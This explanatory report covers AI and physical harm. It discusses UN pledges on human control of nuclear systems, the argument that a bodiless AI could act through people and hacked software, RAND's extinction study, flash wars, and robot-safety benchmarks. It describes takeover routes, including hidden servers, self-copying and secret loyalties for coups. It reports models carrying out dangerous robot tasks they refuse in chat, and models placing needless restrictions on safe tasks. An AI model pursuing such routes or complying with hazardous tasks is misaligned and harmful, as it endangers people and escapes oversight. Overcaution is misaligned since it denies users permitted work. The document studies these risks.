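The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence", so it also applies to older automation. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other governments voluntarily how they carry out those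 policies. It also calls for confidence-building measures and puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. Mexico stressed that the resolution cost nothing and created no new body.

The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. UN Press' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

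France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also for Britain and the United States, has two substantive sentences on the resolution. One says the text does not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and the other repeats the three countries' 2022 pledge. The complaint is partly fair, because the resolution's paragraph on opportunities is mostly about helping disarmament and does not mention that AI might reduce false alarms. Australia and Switzerland had much the same complaint but voted yes. Japan, which like Australia relies on American nuclear protection, abstained over the balance between risks and opportunities.

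Russia gave fuller reasons, recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate argued that states had no shared definition of AI or human control, so any commitment would be speculative and open to different readings. He also said that the nuclear side of AI should not be separated from the wider strategic balance, and that it should be discussed mainly among states with nuclear weapons.

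The point about definitions is true, and it applies equally to the nuclear powers' own pledges. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) shows that some supporters had related doubts. Switzerland thought the text did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons, and that it mixed up the risks of AI with those of any digital system, such as intrusion. India, which abstained, said humans would take any decision to use its weapons but that some concepts needed more discussion. Still, governments can agree without a full definition that human control is absent in the clearest case, where software launches a missile by itself.

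Pakistan objected for different reasons. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Pakistan argued that the resolution left out nuclear risks from AI outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and did not account for differences in how states manage these systems and what they disclose. Egypt voted yes but regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to win over nuclear powers that "still elected to turn their back".

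The resolution's scope explains some of the votes. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a government could accept human control there while refusing a demand that covers every radar, computer and radio link. Scope explains the British and French votes less well, because the phrase "informing and executing" in their own pledge already covers most of what matters in NC3. They probably cared more about who sets the standard. A government interprets its own pledge, but under the resolution 193 countries could hold it to a shared text, and it would be asked to report on its progress. In their RSIS paper, Mennesson and Harjani likewise suggest that the nuclear powers were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. Russia came close to saying this when it said the discussion was mainly for nuclear-armed states.

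### Warning, targeting and advice

States have made their firmest promises about the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which leaders have the least reason to give to a machine. A president who let software decide on nuclear war would give up the most important power of the office. Governments do want to use AI for tasks further removed from the launch decision.

*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, reproduces researcher Alice Saltini's comparison of how American, Chinese and Russian sources discuss AI in nuclear command and control. All three describe a role for AI in early warning, in supporting commanders' decisions and in targeting. American sources stress attack assessment and more resilient command systems. Chinese sources express interest in missile guidance, and Russian sources in predicting damage and planning retaliation.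 These statements of interest do not prove that any country has put such systems into service. Chinese experts have also warned against relying too much on AI.

A crisis could therefore lead to a mistaken nuclear launch even if every state kept its promises. Software might combine satellite and radar data to estimate a 90% chance of attack. A language model might then summarise the situation and recommend the second of three plans drafted by another program. If the president read the summary, agreed and gave the order, and officers turned their keys, a human would have made the decision and humans would have carried it out. If the estimate was wrong because someone had fed false data into the system, the Biden–Xi sentence would have done nothing to prevent the war.

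The 2022 pledge might help, because an officer would have to be involved in assessing the warning. But an officer who sees only the combined score and has a minute to confirm it is in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. To make a difference at this stage, a promise would have to specify what the officer sees, such as the separate sensor readings, and who may overrule the software.

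### Promises about software

Outsiders cannot see whether an officer is weighing a recommendation or just passing it on. No nuclear power will let a rival examine the code that carries its launch orders, because the same access would show the rival how to block or forge them. Even a full inspection could not rule out a later software change, which is also true of drones. The Observer Research Foundation reports that non-nuclear states worry this uncertainty feeds mistrust, because a government that cannot tell how far its rival has automated may assume the worst and automate too.

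Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin made a similar nuclear promise in 1994, when they agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could see whether the other had removed the targets, and either could restore them within minutes. The agreement signaled goodwill while relations were friendly, but it gave almost no protection if they worsened.

A domestic law is easier to check than a promise between rivals because members of Congress and their cleared staff can demand documents, question officers under oath and cut off funding. If the Senate committee's clause became law, Russia and China still could not inspect American software, but they would know that people with access to it had a legal duty to object. Neither country has a legislature that could credibly do the same, so the United States would not get similar assurance about their systems. A president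 might also argue that the Constitution leaves such decisions to the commander in chief.

### Are the promises worth anything?

Sceptics argue that governments have given up only what they never wanted. No nuclear power has announced a plan to let AI launch its weapons, so the promises have not visibly changed any programme. The promises may also do some harm if the public concludes that "human control" has solved the problem while the software that shapes the human's decision remains largely unregulated.

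On a more hopeful view, a promise that requires no change now can still matter later. An American official who wanted to build a dead hand would have to explain why the United States was abandoning a position it had repeated under two presidents, and allies would notice. Officers who opposed the system could cite a public text. RSIS makes a related argument for resolution 80/23, that it gives governments a regular occasion to ask what human control means in practice.

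Both views can be right, because they concern different dangers. Leaders already have good reasons not to let AI launch nuclear weapons, and the promises add a modest political one, which is worth having given how bad the outcome would be. There is little evidence that the promises have affected how anyone builds warning or advisory systems. The argument that they build habits rests mainly on the 2022 pledge's survival and on more countries using similar language, but repeated language is weak evidence that practice has changed.

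### Smaller steps that others could see

Some steps would commit states to less but be easier for other governments to check. The simplest is to publish a policy, as resolution 80/23 recommends. Outsiders could at least see whether a policy existed and whether it named specific functions that AI may not perform, such as authenticating a launch order, or only repeated the words "human control".

Governments could also warn each other about faults. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. States could extend this promise to serious AI errors in those systems. A government might hide an error, but a message sent during a false alarm would be useful right away.

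Advance notice of missile tests is easier to check. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to announce launches of long-range missiles, and each can compare the other's announcements with what its own satellites detect. Notice between Washington and Beijing could be checked the same way. It would also give developers of warning software real cases with known answers to test it on.

The closest precedent for cooperation over unreliable computers is from the end of 1999, when the American and Russian governments feared that the change of date to 2000 would disrupt warning systems. Russian officers spent the New Year period at an air base in Colorado, watching American warning data with American officers. In 2000 the two countries agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow for sharing such data, but never opened it. A revived version would not require either side to disclose code. If one side's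 software indicated an attack, its officers could ask the other side's officers in the same room, though in a real crisis they might not believe the answer.

In May 2026, when President Trump met Xi, China announced a dialogue with the United States on AI. The two governments could easily restate the 2024 sentence there. An agreement to announce missile tests, or to report errors in warning software, would require more of both and let each notice if the other stopped complying.

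## Can an AI without a body or a weapon do physical harm?

The nuclear promises would keep software away from the launch order. This helps only against an AI that has to reach the controls itself, and one of the oldest arguments in AI safety is that a capable AI would not have to. A disembodied AI puts out only information, but people act on text and machines run code. If the AI can get enough of them to act for it, having its own body or weapon adds little.

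### The argument that software is enough

The argument has four premises:

1. An AI can become good enough at planning, persuading, hacking or making money to prevail against people who oppose it.
2. It can communicate with people and with other computers.
3. Some people will do what it wants, because it has persuaded, paid, threatened or deceived them.
4. Software controls many machines, and the AI can take over some of that software.

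It leaves aside why an AI would want to do harm, and asks only whether it could.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the first premise in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists the six "superpowers" he thought most useful for taking control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that met this standard would presumably find some way to move objects. Bostrom accepted that it would eventually need machinery, but thought one accomplice's hands would probably be enough to start with.

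He illustrated this with a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI invents a powerful new technology, orders the parts by email and gets one person, who may not know what the parts are for, to put them together. Finding such a person is easier than getting the invention to work, because it must either work the first time or be tested, and testing takes laboratories.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the same guide, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compared a supercomputer's relation to us with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like that of an elephant, which has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not control what mice do.

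Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, avoids this objection by relying on the number of AIs. He assumes an AI that can do whatever a remote worker can, and no more. Training it would take so much computing power that its owner could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He argues that we would be worried if that many skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. But the comparison assumes, for the sake of argument, that all the copies work together against us.

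Karnofsky also concedes that people could unplug the servers, so even this version requires the AIs to hold some physical space where their computers are safe from shutdown. This could be a building that a human ally rents for them, or part of a company's own data centre, with faked records to hide the computers.

The most recent statement of the argument is *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It compares a confined AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and cites a language model that inadvertently drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. The prison comparison is weaker than it looks, because a jailed boss usually built his organisation while he was free, and his subordinates fear what his men outside will do to them. The parade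 is better evidence, though attending one takes little effort.

### Persuading people

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. AI systems and people tried to change British participants' views on policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and earned bonuses for doing well, but the AI systems still moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than they did.

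In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a professional fundraiser whose firm had worked for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. About four and a half months after the fundraising chats, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

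This supports the third premise, but only for small favours. The experiments did not test whether people would break the law or risk a job, which is very different from giving away pence from an unexpected bonus. The fading matters more for a conspiracy that has to last for years than for a helper who has to act only once.

An AI could also ask a great many people for help. If one person in 10,000 would do something plainly suspicious for it, a million conversations would produce 100 helpers, but 999,900 other people would have received the same request and refused. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that logins and identity checks also limit whom an AI can reach.

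### Paying people

An AI with money can hire people instead of persuading them. The website RentAHuman has offered this service since February 2026. AI agents use it to hire people for errands such as making deliveries, taking photos or attending events, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* explains that an agent searches the profiles, assigns a task and pays in cryptocurrency when it is done, though The Decoder thought the site was probably a joke.

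There is little evidence of actual work to support the site's claims about its size. On the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, the founder claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, which is four cents per user. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that the site earlier claimed more than 70,000 people, when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 job to collect a parcel drew 30 applicants, but nobody completed it. A reporter who tried working through the site earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

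The site's poor record is weak evidence that an AI couldn't hire people, because ordinary freelance websites have for many years let clients pay strangers they never meet. An AI would need an account and a way to pay, and it could pass as a human client. Courier work suits this arrangement particularly well, since couriers seldom know what they are carrying or why.

### Taking over connected machines

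An attack from before the current AI boom supports the fourth premise. In December 2015 hackers used only software to break into the control systems of Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to more than 200,000 customers. Staff restored the power within hours, partly by driving to substations and working the switches by hand.

Attackers now use AI for part of such break-ins. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some on infrastructure organisations.

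The warning concerns break-ins and stolen data, not damaged equipment. "Critical infrastructure" is a broad official category that includes government offices and the police, so an attack on it need not involve a turbine or a water pump. People still choose the targets and supervise the tools, and the FBI named no victims, as ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes. The warning is therefore evidence that AI can do much of the work of entering a network, but not that an AI has acted on its own initiative or moved from an office network to the machinery.

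### What helpers can do about it

The main counterargument is that people who act for an AI can still make their own decisions. Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw early that an atomic bomb was possible but could not build one himself. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and had Albert Einstein sign it. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and when the bombs were ready, President Truman decided how to use them. An AI with an idea for a weapon would likewise need help to build it, and might lose control of it to the people who helped.

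Most of the people who worked on the atomic bomb did not know what they were making until the United States used it. So large numbers of people can contribute to a weapon without having reason to object, at least when a government they trust organises the work.

A plan's chance of leaking depends on how many people it involves and how much each understands. The table uses invented probabilities to show the chance that nobody raises the alarm, assuming each helper decides independently.

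| Helpers | If each has a 5% chance of raising the alarm | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 37% |

The 5% figure might apply to people who see that something is wrong, and the 0.1% figure to people running an errand that looks ordinary. A plan that needs a hundred knowing accomplices will almost certainly leak, while one that needs a hundred unwitting helpers probably won't, although large projects risk exposure even then. A warning also helps only if someone acts on it, and a courier who reports an odd parcel may not get much attention.

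### RAND's study of extinction

The research organisation RAND examined the most extreme kind of harm in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

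They worked through three scenarios:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are too numerous and too widely spread.
- **Engineered disease.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. An AI would have to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves. RAND could neither call this likely nor rule it out.
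- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. RAND considered this a true extinction threat, but could not say how an AI would be instrumental in it.

The last result means the hypothesis did not fully hold, although that scenario requires producing chemicals on an enormous scale while hiding this from everyone who might stop it. None of the three scenarios could happen by accident.

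Vermeer's team at RAND concluded from these scenarios that an AI trying to cause human extinction would fail unless it met four conditions. It would need to have extinction as its objective, have access to key cyber-physical systems (machinery under computer control, such as weapons or chemical plants), persuade or deceive people into helping and into not noticing, and keep running without human maintainers.

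The second and fourth requirements are about physical reach, and the fourth is harder for a disembodied AI to meet. In the disease scenario, people could do the early work, so an AI would not need robots at first. But its helpers would die along with everyone else, and the AI would still be unable to reach the survivors. By then, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to RAND's report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

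Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits highly and a catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear weapons, restricting heat-trapping gases, monitoring more closely for pandemics, and researching AI safety. The first three limit the physical means of mass killing, so they would help whether the attacker was an AI or a person.

### Control takes less than extinction

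The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) replies that RAND measured the wrong thing. It argues that those who seize power rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI that had gained control could then take as long as it liked to pursue its other goals, including human extinction. The Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, also objects that RAND considered only three methods of causing extinction, when a superior intelligence might find others.

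The first point is right, and it seriously limits what RAND's study can show. But Rotterdam is a poor example of power without physical reach. German troops had already invaded, and they occupied the country once it surrendered. The bombing worked because the Dutch knew that more bombers could follow and that soldiers would enforce the terms. An AI with no army would need people or machines to carry out its threats and enforce its terms, such as soldiers who obeyed it, officials it had deceived or weapons it had taken over.

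The second point is harder to assess because no study can test a method that nobody has thought of. The Observatory admits that number crunching can do little to prove or disprove such scenarios, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

### Damage, power and an economy without people

Much of this disagreement disappears once three outcomes are kept apart, because they need very different amounts of physical reach.

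| Outcome | What an AI would need | Would it still depend on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious damage | One successful attack or deception | Only until the damage is done |
| Lasting seizure of power | Force, or a believable threat of it, that it can keep up against resistance | Yes, most people would have to go on working |
| An economy without people | Machines that can mine, build, repair and make more machines | No |

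The argument that software is enough to cause serious physical damage is convincing. Attackers caused the Ukrainian blackout without robots, and a larger attack might need only a few more helpers or a better-chosen target. People can limit such damage by keeping manual controls and staff who know how to use them, but they would be acting after the harm had begun.

A lasting seizure of power is less certain. An AI would have to keep its computers running while people looked for ways to turn them off. It would depend on workers, who would have some power over it, since power-station staff could strike or cut the supply. But rulers have always depended on the people they ruled, and have often stayed in power anyway. Workers would first have to realise who was giving the orders, then coordinate and accept the harm from a shutdown, since they need electricity too. An AI that worked through a government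 or a company might never have to reveal itself.

Software alone cannot run an economy without people. A reader of Understanding AI quoted the claim that few if any robots are agile enough to repair overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Making chips without people would be harder still, because they come from a handful of factories that rely on specialised suppliers in many countries.

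These dependencies would fail at different speeds. If 5% of an AI's servers broke down each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still be working after 13 years. A power grid with no staff might fail within days. An AI with its own electricity supply could therefore outlast the grid by years, but it could not grow.

### How fast robots could change this

RAND has warned in a separate paper that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving as bodies for hostile AI. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly think software limits today's robots more than hardware does. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

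A software update cannot give a machine hands or legs. Factories installed about 526,000 industrial robots in 2021 and 542,000 in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, so annual installations barely grew. Most of these robots are arms bolted to a factory floor and could not climb a pylon. Forecasts for humanoid robots are far more ambitious. Elon Musk said in April 2025 that he was confident Tesla would be making a million a year by 2030. That would be nearly twice the number of industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, and Tesla had barely begun producing humanoids when he said it.

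The growth rate of robot production matters more than the number made at first. Suppose factories make 100,000 robots capable of general repair work in the first year. If output grows by 10% a year, there will be about 1.6 million robots after ten years, and if it doubles every year, about 102 million. Even that is only about 3% of the number of human workers in the world, though robots can work through the night and some could build more robots.

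The reader who quoted the line about repairs suggested banning robots that can do such work, so that computers would still need people. A ban would preserve a safeguard, but it would also leave people doing dangerous jobs such as repairing power lines in storms, and any country that refused to join would gain an advantage. Without a ban, companies will build the robots for commercial reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some companies to put AI in charge of fleets of robots, so an AI might never have to break into the machines it needed. They add that the longer AI takes to become dangerously capable, the more robots there will be for it to use.

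## What changes when an AI controls machines or weapons directly?

An AI can cause serious physical damage without directly controlling machines or weapons, but direct control changes how quickly harm happens, whether anyone can undo it, and how many people have to cooperate. Some of these changes raise the risk and others lower it.

The effect also depends on the kind of harm. In an accident, a machine does harm that nobody intended; in misuse, it does harm that its user intended; and in a loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop it. For example, a drone's short battery life does little to prevent an accident but a lot to limit a loss of control.

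### Harm that nobody can undo

Physical harm is often harder to undo than harm done through software. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, staff can usually restore them from a backup, but they can't undo a broken hip if a robot drops a patient. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a peacekeeping robot that mistakenly injures a passer-by, causing immediate and irreversible damage. The difference is one of degree, since leaked medical records can't be recalled either, and a robot that drops a box in an empty warehouse does little harm.

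Irreversibility raises the risk of all three kinds of harm because it rules out the easiest form of oversight, which is to let a system act, check the result and reverse it if necessary. Someone supervising a robot arm that holds a knife has to judge each movement before it happens. Testing is also harder, because engineers can safely crash a program thousands of times but can't let a delivery robot hit pedestrians to see how it responds. They simulate such cases instead, and Perlo and colleagues describe a persistent "reality gap" between how models act in simulation and in the world.

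### Faster than a person can intervene

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. Damage potential depends on how hazardous the task is, how long the correction takes, and the weapon's rate of attack, ammunition and range. If a supervised gun starts shooting down one friendly aircraft every three seconds, and the crew needs 30 seconds to notice and switch it off, they lose ten aircraft. If the gun has ammunition for only four attacks, it can shoot down only four, however slowly the crew reacts.

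A body slows an AI down, because software can send thousands of messages in the time a gun takes to turn. But speed is more dangerous in a weapon, because nobody can reverse the results. Financial losses can sometimes be reversed. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped push the Dow Jones Industrial Average down by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes. The index soon recovered most of the loss, and exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when a price moves too fast.

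Scharre calls the military equivalent of a stock market flash crash a "flash war", in which opposing machines react to each other and escalate before people can intervene. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) points out that battlefields have no circuit breakers like those that halt trading. Nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards, the way an exchange can cancel trades.

Such escalation depends on both sides' rules for responding, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two hostile countries' armed drones patrol opposite sides of a border, and one fires by mistake. Each side's software answers every attack within two seconds, with 20% more force than it received, and neither side knows the other's rule. Within a minute, the 30th response is about 237 times as strong as the original shot. If each side answered with 20% less force than it received, the exchange would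 die out.

Suppose one country requires a person to approve each of its responses, which takes ten minutes. The same 30 responses then take about two and a half hours. But the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that human involvement may only delay escalation unless there is a way to halt it on all sides. The delay here helps only if the person uses it to order a weaker response or call the other government.

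Physical limits make the worst version of a flash war unlikely. A country with 100 single-use drones cannot carry out 237 attacks, and a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs eight minutes to cover 20 kilometres. A flash war is most plausible where armed machines already operate close together, as ships and drones do in disputed waters.

Nobody has reported a flash war so far. *AI and Autonomy in War*, by the American defence research organisation CNA, argues that common fears about autonomy overlook that armed forces use these systems as one part of a longer process. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) includes the joke that war at machine speed will always be ten years away. Recent drones that choose their own targets weaken that joke, but a drone that attacks a gas station is not exchanging fire with another machine. The argument that a flash war could happen therefore still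 rests on the analogy with markets and on competitive pressure. As Scharre told 80,000 Hours, armed forces have to go faster to keep up with their rivals.

### Out of reach of a stop command

A drone built to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link may also be unable to receive an order to stop. A civilian drone can land when it loses contact, but if a military drone did that, the enemy could defeat it with a jammer. An enemy who learned the stop command could also transmit it. Armed forces therefore have good reasons to build machines that nobody can call back, even though this makes accidents worse.

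When an AI controls a machine directly, how much worse its errors are depends on what the machine carries. Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars, including reusable drones. Suppose the weapons' software mistakes airport radars for military ones, and each reusable drone carries six missiles. A single drone could then fire all six at airport radars.

| Weapon | Example | Airports hit before anyone can correct the fault |
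|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a radar that a person chose | HARM | At most 1 |
| Loitering munition that finds its own radar | Harpy | 1 |
| Reusable drone that waits for approval | Hypothetical | At most 1 |
| Reusable drone that attacks by itself | Hypothetical | 6 |

Nobody can correct a Harpy's mistake in flight, but it has only one warhead, so it can make only one mistaken strike. The crew of the last drone might not learn of the fault until the drone returned with all its weapons used.

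Scharre describes a system as out of effective control whenever it stops acting as its operator intended. A drone that its operator can no longer reach is out of control in a stricter sense, but it is dangerous only for a short time because it comes down when its fuel or battery runs out. A program that has copied itself to rented servers could run for months.

### One flaw in a thousand drones

Suppose 1,000 operators each judge one target per mission, and each independently makes a mistake 1% of the time. Together they make about 10 mistakes per mission and very rarely more than 20. An army replaces them with 1,000 drones that run the same model, which fails in 1% of situations. All the drones face the same situation on a given mission, such as fog. They still average 10 mistakes per mission, but they make none on 99 missions out of 100 and 1,000 on the other.

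| | 1,000 operators | 1,000 drones, one model | 1,000 drones split among three unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mistakes per mission | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of more than 20 mistakes | About 0.15% | 1% | About 3% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are wrong | Practically zero | 1% | 1 in a million |

Dividing a fleet among three models makes large failures more frequent than using one model, but each failure usually affects only a third of the fleet. An army with one model might also miss the problem in testing, because there is a 60% chance that 50 test missions would all go perfectly. Over 100 real missions, it would have a 63% chance of at least one total failure.

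Real cases lie between these extremes. Drones in different places meet different situations, and people make shared mistakes too, like the Patriot crews whom the Army had trained to trust their system. But an enemy who discovers which situation confuses the model can create it deliberately, raising the failure rate above 1%. Scharre warns that hacking or a software error could turn large numbers of weapons on friendly forces at once. He cites eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment.

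Software that doesn't control machines fails in the same way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff around the world had to repair them. One update can also remove a flaw from every drone that shares the software, while retraining 1,000 operators takes months. But armed drones may fire before the flaw is fixed.

### Recognising a danger and acting on it

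A shared model is especially dangerous if it reports high confidence when it is wrong. Scharre describes a study in which image-recognition software reported animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in patterns that looked like static to people. Such errors are hard for a supervisor to predict because no person would make them. More testing helps, but Defense One (2015) points out that testers can protect a system only against risks they know about.

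Language models now control robots directly, and researchers have begun to measure how well they handle harmful requests. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) describe asking four chatbots in December 2023 to rate tasks for a robot. No robot acted on the answers. Of 31 harmful tasks, HuggingChat approved ten, ChatGPT eight, Google's Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. All four approved taking away people's mobility aids without permission. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected "sexual predation" by name but accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes.

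Azeem and colleagues also tested for discrimination. When completing sentences for a security patrol, Mistral 7B rated Black, Arab and Muslim people, among others, as higher risks than Europeans. In an armed robot, such a bias could affect whom it treats as a threat. The models tested are long out of date, and the chatbots rated the acceptability of each task only once.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark uses hospital injury reports and altered photographs to test whether a model can recognise undesirable instructions to a robot. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, found that Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time. When the prompt told it to treat good as bad, agreement fell to 33.6%. They then gave the model a constitution, a long list of written rules, and asked whether the instruction broke them.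 Agreement was 87.7% with a normal prompt and 80.9% with the hostile one, so the rules helped much more against misuse than with ordinary judgement. The best constitution was about 300,000 characters long, which would slow a robot down.

A later version of the benchmark tested models on visual input. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. Accuracy at recognising risks in video was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude. In another task, models had to point to objects that a robot could handle, given a description of its limits, such as how much it can lift. Their choices broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller, faster models generally did worse, but robots often need them to react in time.

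Results from late 2026 seem to conflict. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed models scenes from generated videos and asked them to choose a response, such as proceeding, refusing, taking precautions or calling a person. By this measure, leading models are too cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with fully correct answers for 56.1% of single images and 61.5% of image sequences. It never accepted a harmful goal, but it failed to let the robot simply proceed in 49.2% of the safe single-image tasks.

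*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when models controlled a robot. The researchers gave seven leading models five dangerous tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup, and varied only how the models acted.

| What the model did | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Answered a user's written request | 73% |
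| Wrote a plan, told that it controlled a robot | 84% |
| Wrote code for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Moved a simulated robot's grippers | 19% |
| The same, told what the objects were | 18% |
| Moved a real robot's grippers (six models, 612 trials) | 18% |
| Moved a real robot's joints (three models, 252 trials) | 41% |

Four of the models appear in both studies, so the tests probably explain the difference. Cui and colleagues offer refusal as one of the answers and ask about risks, which prompts a model to look for them. Sun and colleagues give a model an instruction and a pair of robot arms, and most of the hazards come from the object, not the wording of the instruction. The models often had the necessary knowledge. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 pouring trials but still went ahead in 18 of those. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but did not refuse in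 any of its trials on the real robot.

Each of the five tasks had only one wording, and one task, stabbing a doll, injures nobody. The study also did not test humans for comparison, and a tired kitchen helper might put the can on the burner too. Still, the fall in refusals is large and appears both on a real robot and in simulation, so a model's good behaviour in conversation is poor evidence of how it will behave when it controls a machine.

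Safety training can help, but it can also make a model too restrictive. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, and its share of fully correct answers on image sequences rose from 13.1% to 27.4%. The trained model accepted no harmful goals in the sequences, but it put needless restrictions on 71.9% of the safe ones. Owners may switch off a safeguard that interrupts most of their robot's work.

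AI models' physical skill is improving fast. In *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on four handling tasks. The framework's "guards" sit between the model and the motors and can limit or block a movement. An earlier evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which stopped after unsafe actions damaged the robot, shows why guards are useful. Every physical action has to pass through the motors, so engineers have a natural place to check it. But a guard that limits only force and distance would not prevent a robot from gently placing the can on the burner.

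### When no soldier has to agree

Soldiers can refuse an order, and replacing them with machines that carry out any order removes that protection. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials sent troops into Moscow to seize power. Members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could make such refusals irrelevant. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone who helped build military AI could give it a secret loyalty, and a small group could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems. Physical actuation adds most to the risk of misuse here, because an AI without a body could plan a coup and monitor its opponents, but people would still have to occupy the ministries.

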